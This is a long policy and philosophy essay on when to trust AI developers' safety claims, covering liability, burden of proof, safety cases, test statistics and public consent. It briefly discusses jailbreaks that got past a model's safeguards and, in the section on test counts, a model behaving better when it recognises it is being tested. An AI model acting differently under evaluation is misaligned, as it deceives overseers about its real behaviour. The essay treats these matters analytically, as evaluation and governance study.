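In *Caveat Auditor*, McBrayer (2024) argues that listeners should adjust their trust to a speaker's incentives, just as buyers are wary of sellers. His main example is a used-car salesman, who wants a high price while the buyer wants the truth about the car. In *Epistemic Autonomy, Trust, and Conflicts of Interest*, Brecka (2024) discusses this example and McBrayer's further claim that expertise makes the problem worse, because an expert is better able to deceive. AI developers are in the salesman's position, since they know their models best and earn more if people think the models are safe.

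Brecka notes that a conflict of interest usually just weakens the support that the speaker's word would have given a claim. It does not show that the claim is false. A buyer who learns that a car salesman works on commission has no new evidence that the brakes are bad, and should go back to what they thought of the brakes before he spoke. The conflict matters even if the speaker is honest, because interests can influence people without their noticing.

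If this reasoning applies to OpenAI, it also applies to drug makers and airlines, since they too profit when customers believe their products are safe. Defenders of default trust could take this as a sign that the reasoning is wrong, because people are right to take pills and board planes without asking to see test results.

But passengers do not depend on the airline's word alone. Aviation software has to meet strict standards, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how these make manufacturers document the software throughout its life so that authorities can audit it. Drug makers generally need a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine. The airline's interest in being believed is a reason for doubt, but Brecka points out that further facts can cancel such a reason, and outside checks do so here. The comparison therefore justifies trusting AI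 developers only to the extent that similar checks support their claims.

*In Trust We Trust* (Levy, 2022) defends default trust under a similar condition. In one of Levy's cases, a scientist invented a professor on Twitter and then announced her death from COVID-19. Levy thinks the academics who believed in her until the hoax was exposed behaved properly. Researchers could not get anything done if they checked every claim they relied on, and the paper reporting the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had more than 5,000 authors. But Levy recommends default trust only for people in well-functioning networks that filter out deception, and only until fraud becomes so common that trusting does more harm than good. Science has peer review and rival laboratories to catch deception, but a developer can post a safety claim on its own website without any comparable check.

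Another argument for default trust is that disbelief can wrong an honest speaker. Brecka quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that it is an insult not to be believed. This seems a weak reason to believe a corporation, and it is also a reason to believe the corporation's critics. Anyone who trusts the developer by default should also trust a teenager who says that a chatbot encouraged self-harm.

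### Liability, reputation and competition

People buy kettles without asking for a test report because they assume that a company selling dangerous ones would have to compensate the victims and would lose customers, and that its rivals would point out the problem. Like the customers in Baier's shop, they can rely on the seller's incentives without believing in its goodwill. Leaving safety to these incentives also spares officials from predicting which products will be dangerous, because courts can wait until harm occurs and penalise only the firms that caused it.

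Courts can also demand more than an industry's usual standard of care. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse skipping a cheap and useful test by saying that its competitors skip it too. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, may already carry legal weight in this way.

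A simple inequality shows when liability gives a company enough reason to be careful. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* by *d*. The precaution is worth taking for society if

*C* < *d* × *H*

but it pays the company only if

*C* < *d* × *s* × *H*

where *s* is the share of the harm that the company expects to pay for. The argument from commerce works well when *s* is close to 1.

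For a catastrophe, *s* may be far below 1. Suppose a $1 billion precaution removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 trillion disaster. The precaution saves society $5 billion on average. But a developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves the company only $500 million on average, and a company that cared only about money would not take it. Higher damages would not help, because the disaster would bankrupt the company anyway.

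The nuclear industry has also faced this problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of American nuclear operators at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues note that this helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the damage an accident could do. Defenders of the market can answer that the law should require AI developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering liability caps to developers that obtain federal certification. Either measure might work, but under both, someone other than the user inspects the developer, so the user no longer depends on the developer's word.

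The share *s* also falls when victims cannot trace the harm to the developer. In lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm, for example, the family of a teenager who became suicidal after months of conversations with a chatbot may struggle to show what would have happened without it. A similar problem arises in medicine when a doctor makes a decision with the help of an AI system, since both contributed to the result. If only one family in ten can prove its case, *s* is about 0.1. Defenders can reply that courts could award ten times the damages, or require the developer to prove that its product was not the cause. Those remedies could work for harms that a company can afford, but legislatures have to adopt them, and the European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

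People who never use the product can often sue if it injures them, but they cannot punish the company by switching to a competitor. Competition may even work against them, because some customers will prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. Nuclear law offers a partial answer. Operators remain liable when outsiders exploit inadequate security to cause harm, and Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should likewise remain responsible when others misuse their systems.

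Reputation and competition discipline a company only for failures that customers can notice. Kierans and colleagues say that competition also encourages AI companies to race ahead at the expense of safety, and that secrecy about testing makes it hard to assign liability after an accident. A court cannot decide whether a developer took reasonable care if there are no records of what it did. The market argument therefore works only if developers keep evidence that a court could examine, in addition to giving assurances in good faith.

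A company may avoid looking for bad news even when a disaster could ruin it. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance with procedures in Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

### The cost of waiting

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation" in a book of that name. He argues that people should generally be free to try out new technologies unless objectors make a compelling case that serious harm would follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear.

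Delay also harms people, though they are hard to identify. Suppose that a medical chatbot would save 100 lives a month and that a safety review takes three months. During the review, 300 people die whom the chatbot would have saved. If the review has a 1% chance of catching a fault that would have killed 10,000 people, it saves 100 lives on average, so it does more harm than good. And since no amount of testing can fully prove that a model is safe, requiring such proof would keep every model off the market forever.

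OpenAI has made a related argument for releasing its models widely. In its 2023 strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, the company argued that gradual releases give the public and institutions time to understand and adapt to AI. It has also argued that developers have to learn from real use because no laboratory can foresee everything people will do with a model.

These arguments are strong when mistakes are small and reversible. If the fault in the example could kill a million people, the same review would save 10,000 lives on average and be well worth three months. Fixing problems as they appear also works only if somebody notices them in time and a fix is possible. A company can change a chatbot that runs on its own servers but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

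OpenAI's argument is also in tension with any confident safety claim, because a company that releases a product partly to find out what goes wrong with it does not yet know how safe it is. It can honestly say that it has tested for certain harms, expects to find others, and will correct them. Users can trust that statement much more easily than a promise of safety, though it is less appealing as advertising.

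Safety requirements can also protect the companies that already dominate a market. A developer with billions in revenue could easily afford a $10 million review that might put a start-up out of business. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, who then led the White House's work on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports the charge but doubts it. After years of covering companies, he believes that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sincerely hold their views.

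A rule can favour big companies even if everyone who campaigned for it was sincere, so critics should look at what the rule would do. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by exempting smaller developers. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Few start-ups can afford that much computing.

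Sacks's charge is also weak support for trusting developers by default. If a leading AI company would frighten the public to gain an advantage over its competitors, it might also reassure the public to sell its products. Someone who believes the charge has reason to discount what developers say about safety, whether alarming or reassuring. But if Clark is sincere, users should take seriously his statement, in the essay Sacks attacked, that developers do not fully understand the systems they are building.

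### When to take a developer's word

Trusting a developer by default is reasonable when it can know whether its safety claim is true and when a false claim would probably be discovered while the damage was still small. The company must also stand to lose enough if it is wrong, including when the people it harms are not its customers. When a company has a strong interest in being believed, these conditions have to provide the assurance that audits and licences provide for airlines.

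Adults can accept many claims about ordinary use until they have reason not to. If a developer says that its chatbot can summarise a document accurately or will refuse to write explicit stories, many users will soon find out whether it does, and most failures will do little harm. The case for trust is weaker for a teenager in distress, because a single bad reply could do irreversible harm before anyone reported a pattern.

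Users can also trust by default a developer's claims about its own staff and procedures, since an employee could expose a lie. A parent can reasonably believe that OpenAI aims to review flagged conversations within an hour, but the claim that the software flags the right ones needs its own evidence.

A developer's promise deserves trust by default as long as keeping it remains in the company's interest. Promises that might one day require the developer to delay a profitable model are more difficult. Users have good reason to rely on such a promise if a contract or law would make it expensive to break, but much less reason if the company can rewrite it at any time.

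Claims that a model cannot contribute to a catastrophe fail nearly every condition for trusting developers by default. The developer cannot be sure that the model lacks an ability, the first clear sign of a mistake might be the disaster itself, and no company could compensate everyone affected. A sincere developer may still be right, but its word alone is not enough reason to accept the claim.

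## The case for making developers prove safety first

If a developer's word is not enough, someone has to supply the missing evidence, and the decision has to go against them if they don't. People who would put this burden of proof on the developer argue that it creates the risk, since a chatbot cannot give a teenager dangerous advice until a company has built and released it. The developer also collects the revenue, while much of the harm falls on users and on people who never used the product. It holds most of the existing evidence, such as test results, records of past failures and knowledge of how it trained the model, and it can produce new evidence far more cheaply than anyone else. If running and grading a test conversation costs one cent, three million of them cost $30,000. OpenAI could easily pay that once, whereas parents who wanted to run the tests themselves would each have to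 pay it. So before the developer exposes anyone else to the risk, it should find out how large the risk is and show its results.

The argument needs all of these premises. Cyclists create risks for pedestrians without having to prove anything first, because the risks are small and pedestrians understand them. Profit matters less than it may seem, since a charity that gave away a dangerous model would owe people the same evidence. The profit motive is mainly a reason why a company should not be the only judge of its own results. The argument depends most on the premise about cost, which is weakest for catastrophic harms, where even a rich developer may be unable to get the evidence.

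The burden of proof can apply to what a developer says or to what it releases. The weaker version bars a company from calling a model safe for teenagers without adequate evidence, a standard advertising law already applies to sellers. The company could comply by not making the claim. The stronger version bars it from releasing the model until it has shown that the model is safe enough, whatever it advertises. Only the stronger version does much to protect people who never hear the safety claim, such as a classmate whom a ChatGPT user talks about attacking.

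### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear power

Some industries already work under the stronger version. An American drug company has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) well-controlled trials showing that a new drug does what its label says, and tests showing that it is safe for that use. If the evidence falls short, the FDA refuses the application without having to show that the drug is harmful. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that candidate drugs often don't work and often have serious safety problems even when they do. Approval still doesn't prove a drug harmless. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of producing no cases of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after the drug goes on sale.

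Aircraft makers must make any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. That comes to about one failure per billion flight hours. Manufacturers analyse what could go wrong, write down what each critical system has to do, and verify that the software does this and nothing harmful. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can later order corrections or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. That model had passed certification before two of the aircraft crashed, so demanding proof first does not prevent every mistake.

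The operator of an American nuclear plant has to submit a detailed safety analysis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants a licence only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), engineers in such industries build to precise specifications, trace possible accidents back to their causes, and add backup equipment and physical containment.

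Nobody can reliably predict an AI model's effects from its design, and developers discover much of what it can do only after training it. In this respect a model resembles a drug more than an aircraft, because people have to try it and observe what happens. But AI models have many more uses than the short list approved for a drug, and some users deliberately try to make them misbehave.

### Who wants this for AI

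Amodei, who runs Anthropic, used the FAA as his model in his June 2026 essay. Until then he had favoured transparency laws, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and early rules might have missed the real ones. He now argued that the risks had arrived, and that a qualified third party should test every model above a certain amount of computing power for its level of risk in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. These tests would not cover bad advice to a distressed teenager, so ChatGPT for Teens could meet all the requirements and still give its users such advice.

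Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, which is the duty to present evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic's detailed plans put the burden of production on developers but leave much of the burden of persuasion with the government. In the *Advanced AI Framework* that accompanied the essay, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their models, publish the results and show how they reduced the risks. An agency could act against a company that skipped these steps. But one option in the framework would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, and another would require it to go to court.

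Anthropic later gave lawmakers a draft bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, an evaluator who found a serious enough threat would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce, which would then have to take its evidence to a federal judge. Unlike a new drug, an AI model could apparently be on the market under this bill while the evidence about it was inconclusive.

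Other developers have also made proposals. OpenAI published one eight days before Anthropic's, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would start with voluntary reviews up to 30 days before release. Once the method had been shown to work, models would have to pass before anyone could deploy them in the United States. Marcus, who had asked the Senate for something similar in 2023, welcomed the plan in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. In November 2026 Amodei extended the burden from release to development. His new proposals, listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), include safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance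 their models further.

American lawmakers have been more cautious. The White House's June 2026 executive order on testing powerful models was formally voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law.

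### What a safety case contains

A developer that accepts the burden needs a way to set out its proof. A safety case does this by connecting a claim to evidence through explicit arguments. Here is an invented one for OpenAI's parental alerts. The top claim is that when a teenager on a linked account expresses suicidal intent, the parent receives an alert within an hour at least 95% of the time. Three sub-claims support it:

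- The software promptly flags at least 98% of such conversations. The evidence is its score on several thousand realistic conversations that clinicians wrote and the engineers had never seen.
- Staff approve at least 99% of the correctly flagged conversations within 50 minutes. The evidence is their time records and a second review of a random sample.
- At least 99% of approved alerts reach the parent within five minutes. The evidence is the delivery records.

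The argument connects them by adding up the losses at each step, which are at most 2%, 1% and 1% of the cases, so at least 96% get through. The safety case also has to state its assumptions: that real teenagers' messages resemble those in the test conversations, that they use the linked account, that nobody has changed the software since the tests, and that the reviewers can keep up on a busy night.

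A critic can now attack a particular step. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers received no alerts on more than a dozen accounts. If each account had independently had a 95% chance of producing an alert, the odds against twelve failures in a row would be more than a thousand trillion to one, so a sub-claim or an assumption would have to be false. Perhaps the software treats new accounts differently, or the testers' messages were unlike those in the developer's tests. OpenAI's actual promise of "stronger built-in safety protections" is harder to refute because it is less definite.

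Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, argue that a claim with this kind of support can count as knowledge, but only fallible knowledge. A mathematical proof with true premises and no mistakes guarantees its conclusion, whereas a safety case relies on tests, experience and assumptions, so its conclusion can have excellent support and still be wrong. Certainty is even harder to reach with AI, because nobody can fully understand how a trained model works and because different organisations use the same model for purposes its makers never considered.

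They also separate facts about safety from the value judgements behind them. An engineer can measure whether a lift's cables meet the required strength, but someone first had to decide how strong they should be. A developer that calls a model "safe enough" is reporting that the model met some requirement. Listeners learn little from this unless they know what the requirement was and who chose it.

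Kaas and Habli take their rules for communicating such claims from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described how people cooperate in conversation. Speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, avoid saying anything they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear. Under these rules, a developer whose evidence supports a 95% success rate should tell parents that alerts sometimes fail and when this is most likely, instead of telling them "we will alert you". Parents need to know this more than they need to know how the software works.

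The paper assumes that the speaker wants to persuade the listener of something true, which gives anyone selling a product the benefit of the doubt. In one of its model conversations, a patient asks how a clinician can be sure that a program will correctly predict when the patient can come off a ventilator. The clinician acknowledges that such procedures carry risks, says that the program's predictions agree with clinical judgement, and expresses confidence that it will be right. This answer might reassure the patient, but it leaves out the program's error rate, which is close to what the patient asked for.

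### How many tests would be enough

A developer faces the same limit as the parent who typed twenty prompts. After *n* clean, independent tests, it can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. That figure comes from setting the chance of a clean result to 5% and solving for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. So 3,000 tests with no failures support a claim that the model fails less than once in 1,000 prompts, and a one-in-a-million claim needs about 3 million. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the one-in-a-million claim would need about 4.7 million tests. A developer that retrains the model to remove the failure has a new model and should restart the count.

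The 95% in such results means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of showing no failures in the test. People easily misread it as the probability that the claim is true. If twenty developers each tested a model that failed exactly at the limit, about one of them would see no failures and could announce that result. Even if a model does fail no more than once in a million prompts, it could still give up to 1,000 dangerous replies a day when it handles a billion prompts daily.

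Aviation could not meet its safety standard by testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is about 50%. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years of testing.

Engineers avoid this by studying the design. If their analysis makes them 95% confident that a system contains no faults, then *n* hours without a failure justify expecting about 10*n* more. A new type of aircraft might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, when few are in service, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough for that year. Each year without a failure then adds evidence that the next will be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody can currently understand AI systems well enough to justify this tenfold extrapolation.

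They recommend surrounding the AI with simpler systems that engineers *can* verify. The quiet hours in ChatGPT's parental controls could work like this. An ordinary timer that blocks the account at night does not depend on what the model has learned, and OpenAI could come close to proving that it works. But software that spots suicidal thoughts has to interpret language, which probably requires AI, so it would have some of the same weaknesses as the system it monitors.

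The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. But people who want forbidden help reword a request until something works, rather than sending random prompts. They can then post the successful wording online, where it may work for everyone. Before Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, its staff, the American and British governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards very broadly. Researchers at Amazon nevertheless identified what Anthropic called a potential narrow jailbreak, and ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic had to withdraw the model days after its release.

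How and where a system is used also changes after testing. Kaas and Habli imagine a London hospital's ventilator program being used in Tokyo, where it might systematically misjudge patients who differ from those in its training data. Lee and colleagues add that many companies build products on another developer's model, which may change without notice.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. A reader commenting on Marcus's essay compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 3 million tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300,000 provide evidence about ordinary use, so a clean result supports an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 100,000, not one in a million. The developer may not know which tests the model recognised, so it cannot simply correct the figure.

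Claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability need a different kind of evidence, because many unskilled attempts to bring out an ability may miss what one expert could find. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) judged it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time would overlook important threats or underestimate what models could do. It suggested giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training. If evaluators still cannot get dangerous help from the model, the claim becomes more credible. But anyone who steals the model gains the same advantages, so the claim also depends on the developer's security.

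### Objections

Nobody has agreed how much proof of safety is enough. On June 12, 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone. Anthropic said the jailbreak demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still wanted the government to have the power to restrict dangerous technologies but called its concern about Anthropic's models vague. Fable 5 returned after about three weeks, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*.

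This episode is a good reason to set the standard before a release instead of arguing about it afterwards. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that the two sides soon turned to developing a common technical framework for evaluating jailbreaks. Some of the disagreement is about values, but a simple calculation shows what people have to decide. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and a loss *H* if it is not. Release is worthwhile on average only if the probability that the model is unsafe is below

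*B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the possible loss from releasing a system is nine times the benefit, the developer's evidence has to show that the probability of that loss is below 10%. If the loss is 9,999 times the benefit, the probability has to be below one in 10,000. A tool that summarises documents therefore needs much less proof of safety than a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

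A legal threshold should specify both how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the draft bill would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. This specifies the size of the harm but not its likelihood, since "imminently risks" could mean a chance of 1% or 60%. Developers could instead show that a new model is no more dangerous than those already available, as Anthropic did when it pointed out what other models could find. This is easier to test, but nobody proved that the older models were safe either.

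For some new risks, no amount of evidence may be enough. Amodei wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and the blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he asserts this without really arguing for it. A developer that carried the burden of proof would have to support such a claim. Defenders of the rule reply that proof means evidence that meets a set standard, not certainty. A developer that cannot meet the standard can release a weaker model, limit who may use it, or put a simpler system around it. If none of that is enough, it should not release the model. Critics can fairly say that this might amount to a ban on the most powerful systems, but some supporters of the rule would accept that.

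*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) suggests strict liability instead, which already applies to blasting with dynamite. The developer would have to pay for any harm, however careful it had been, and courts would not need to decide which precautions were reasonable. This rule is attractive for cases like the hacking of companies by OpenAI's agents. But no developer could pay for a catastrophe, which is why *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, calls for licensing and testing first.

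Companies might also produce safety documents without making their systems safer. Kaas and Habli recount that older safety rules led to "box ticking", because firms focused on complying with standards rather than understanding their risks. Safety cases were partly a remedy for this, but they can become paperwork too, since the company writing one wants it to reach a particular conclusion. Amodei warns from Anthropic's experience with its own policies that companies following a rigid list of requirements could easily put 95% of their compliance effort into things that hardly matter while overlooking some of the biggest risks. A regulator can reduce this problem by reopening the case after every serious incident, punishing misleading statements, and paying people to search for false assumptions, which is harder to do with a checklist.

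Proving safety also takes time, and defenders of default trust are right that delay can lead to deaths. Amodei takes this seriously in medicine, where he wants regulators to speed up approvals and consider accepting AI simulations in place of some experiments, even as he asks for stricter control of AI itself. The delays proposed for AI are much shorter than those for drugs. Hassabis's review would take up to 30 days, and Amodei's November plan includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may be used to help build its successor. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. This is evidence that most people would accept some delay, but it doesn't show that any particular delay is worthwhile.

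Developers could also shorten the wait by releasing a model to a small group first and expanding access as the evidence grows, much as a new aircraft starts with a small fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users of such a system face more risk than later ones, but think this is ethical because the risk is acceptably low from the start. Engineers have studied aircraft designs well enough to support that claim, but the first teenagers to use a new chatbot would have no such assurance. They would be helping to produce the evidence that protects later users, and could reasonably object if nobody had asked them to take part.

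## The case for requiring the public's agreement

A surgeon may know that an operation is 99% safe and still may not perform it on a patient who refuses, because the patient decides whether the 1% risk is worth taking. Some critics of AI developers apply the same reasoning to the first teenagers who try a new chatbot, and to everyone else whom a powerful model might harm. They argue that a developer that satisfies the experts has shown only how large the risk is, and that the people exposed to a serious risk are still entitled to accept or refuse it.

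### Who bears the risk and who decides

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has developed this idea into an ethics of imposed risk. Cost-benefit analysis adds up everybody's expected gains and losses and approves an activity if the total is positive. Hansson objects that the total doesn't show who gains and who loses. If a chemical plant earns its owners $10 million a year and does $1 million of expected harm to the people next door, the analysis approves the plant, but the neighbours may get nothing except the harm. Hansson asks who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision. When a ChatGPT user talks about attacking a classmate, OpenAI has decided how the system responds and earns the revenue, while the classmate is only exposed to the risk.

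Hansson starts by presuming that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk. Taken literally, this right would forbid almost everything, since anybody who drives to work endangers pedestrians a little. Asking everyone's permission would not solve this. If a project put 10,000 people at risk and each were independently 99.9% likely to agree, the chance of all of them agreeing would be about one in 22,000. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

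*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to keep such a right from causing paralysis by prohibiting ordinary activity. One counts a risk as a violation of rights only above some threshold. The other lets people infringe the right if they compensate those affected. The paper finds significant practical problems with both, and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. That is hard to do for AI, because even a limit of a one-in-a-million risk of death per person would let a company expose a billion people to that risk and expect to kill 1,000 of them.

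*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) proposes rethinking risk instead of rights. A risk can be measured by how abnormal things would have to be for the harm to happen, as well as by how probable the harm is. If a careful driver with sound brakes hits someone, something has gone wrong that calls for an explanation. A chatbot that gives one dangerous reply in 100,000 may look worse by this measure than by its failure rate, because its developer expects some dangerous replies even when nothing unusual has happened.

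Hansson answers that others may override the right if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies, because most pedestrians also depend on vehicles. An AI model would qualify only if the people who bear its risks also share in its benefits. The company that sells the model is badly placed to judge whether their share is fair.

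### Technology as an experiment on society

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) defines a technology as experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Google's camera-equipped glasses fit this definition, but a new bridge of a familiar design does not. Van de Poel draws on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows what it will do to society, and by the time people know, it may be too entrenched to change. Releasing such a technology is therefore an experiment on the public.

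Medical researchers need their subjects' informed consent, and the engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger proposed the same rule for technology. Van de Poel rejects it as too narrow. A developer often cannot identify everyone whom a technology will affect. Even if it could, each of them would have a veto, however large the benefits to everybody else. The information that a rational person would want may also not exist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described this last problem when he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026).

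Van de Poel replaces individual consent with sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment. Four protect people's autonomy. Participants must know about the experiment, a democratically legitimate body must approve it, and participants must be able to influence how it runs and to withdraw. Since a majority might approve an experiment that sacrifices a minority, other conditions require extra protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of dangers and benefits, and compensation for any irreversible harm.

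Under this framework, people can agree even when the risks are unknown. Volunteers in a drug trial do not know what the drug will do to them, but they can agree if somebody monitors the results and will stop the trial when things go wrong. Parents could agree to a chatbot trial for teenagers on the same terms. The conditions are much harder to meet for a model that people can download, because the public cannot later vote to withdraw it, or for one that might cause a pandemic, because nobody can opt out of a pandemic.

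### Power and the duty to explain

Even a perfectly safe system can give its owner power over other people. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's options, prospects and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. A company governs people when it uses computer systems to set and enforce the rules of an institution they depend on, as social media platforms do. Lazar's examples of decisions that someone might have to explain include which prompts ChatGPT will refuse.

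Lazar argues that people who govern must use their power for good ends, in the right way, and with a right to hold it. To have that right, even competent people need authorisation from those they govern, through a democratic process. Like consent, authorisation is doubtful when people do not know what they are authorising, and they must be able to withdraw it. In Lazar's example, a town appoints 100 litter wardens by a secret lottery and keeps no record. A resident who is ordered to pick up litter cannot tell whether the order comes from a warden or an impostor, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the wardens any authority.

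The powerful must be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether they are using their power properly. They owe this explanation mainly to the political community, not only to the people a decision affects. A developer that decided by itself what risk of a pandemic counts as "acceptably low" would owe the public an explanation of how it chose the figure, even if the figure was sensible.

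*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) defends an individual right that protects what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to tell decision-makers what you want, plan around their rules and challenge their mistakes. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model for evaluating teachers, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. People also need explanations to have a useful say in the rules. Vredenburgh imagines an American regulator asking the public whether internet providers should treat all data equally, without giving any reasons for or against. Most people could not give a useful answer. They would have the same difficulty judging, without an explanation, whether an AI model that had passed its biological weapons tests was ready for release.

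Vredenburgh would have companies explain the main rules and the reasons for them, but not every detail, and experts could help people use that information for free. But the right to an explanation that she defends applies to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, which fits a school or a credit-scoring system better than a chatbot that a family can delete. She also thinks that people generally have a claim to have their interests taken into account in private decisions, but not to equal influence over them. Her argument therefore supports explanation more strongly than it supports a public vote.

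*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no such right, not even one based on the idea that power must be justified to the public. Supporters of requiring the public's agreement can accept this and still demand explanations, because nobody can give informed agreement without them.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for public agreement is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only on two conditions: scientists must broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the project must have "strong public buy-in". The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

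More than 70,000 people have signed the statement. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists signatories including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, and a papal adviser on AI.

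The second condition goes beyond safety. It would keep superintelligence illegal even if every scientist thought it safe, as long as the public did not want it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", but that describes only the first condition. The concerns listed in the preamble include economic obsolescence and lost freedom and dignity as well as extinction, and a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly could still put everybody else out of work. Scientists can predict such a change, but their expertise does not give them the right to accept it on other people's behalf.

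The statement leaves open how much buy-in is "strong", whose buy-in is needed and who would measure it. In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because someone can want regulation without opposing the race. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK" and that the institute had, although it polled only Americans.

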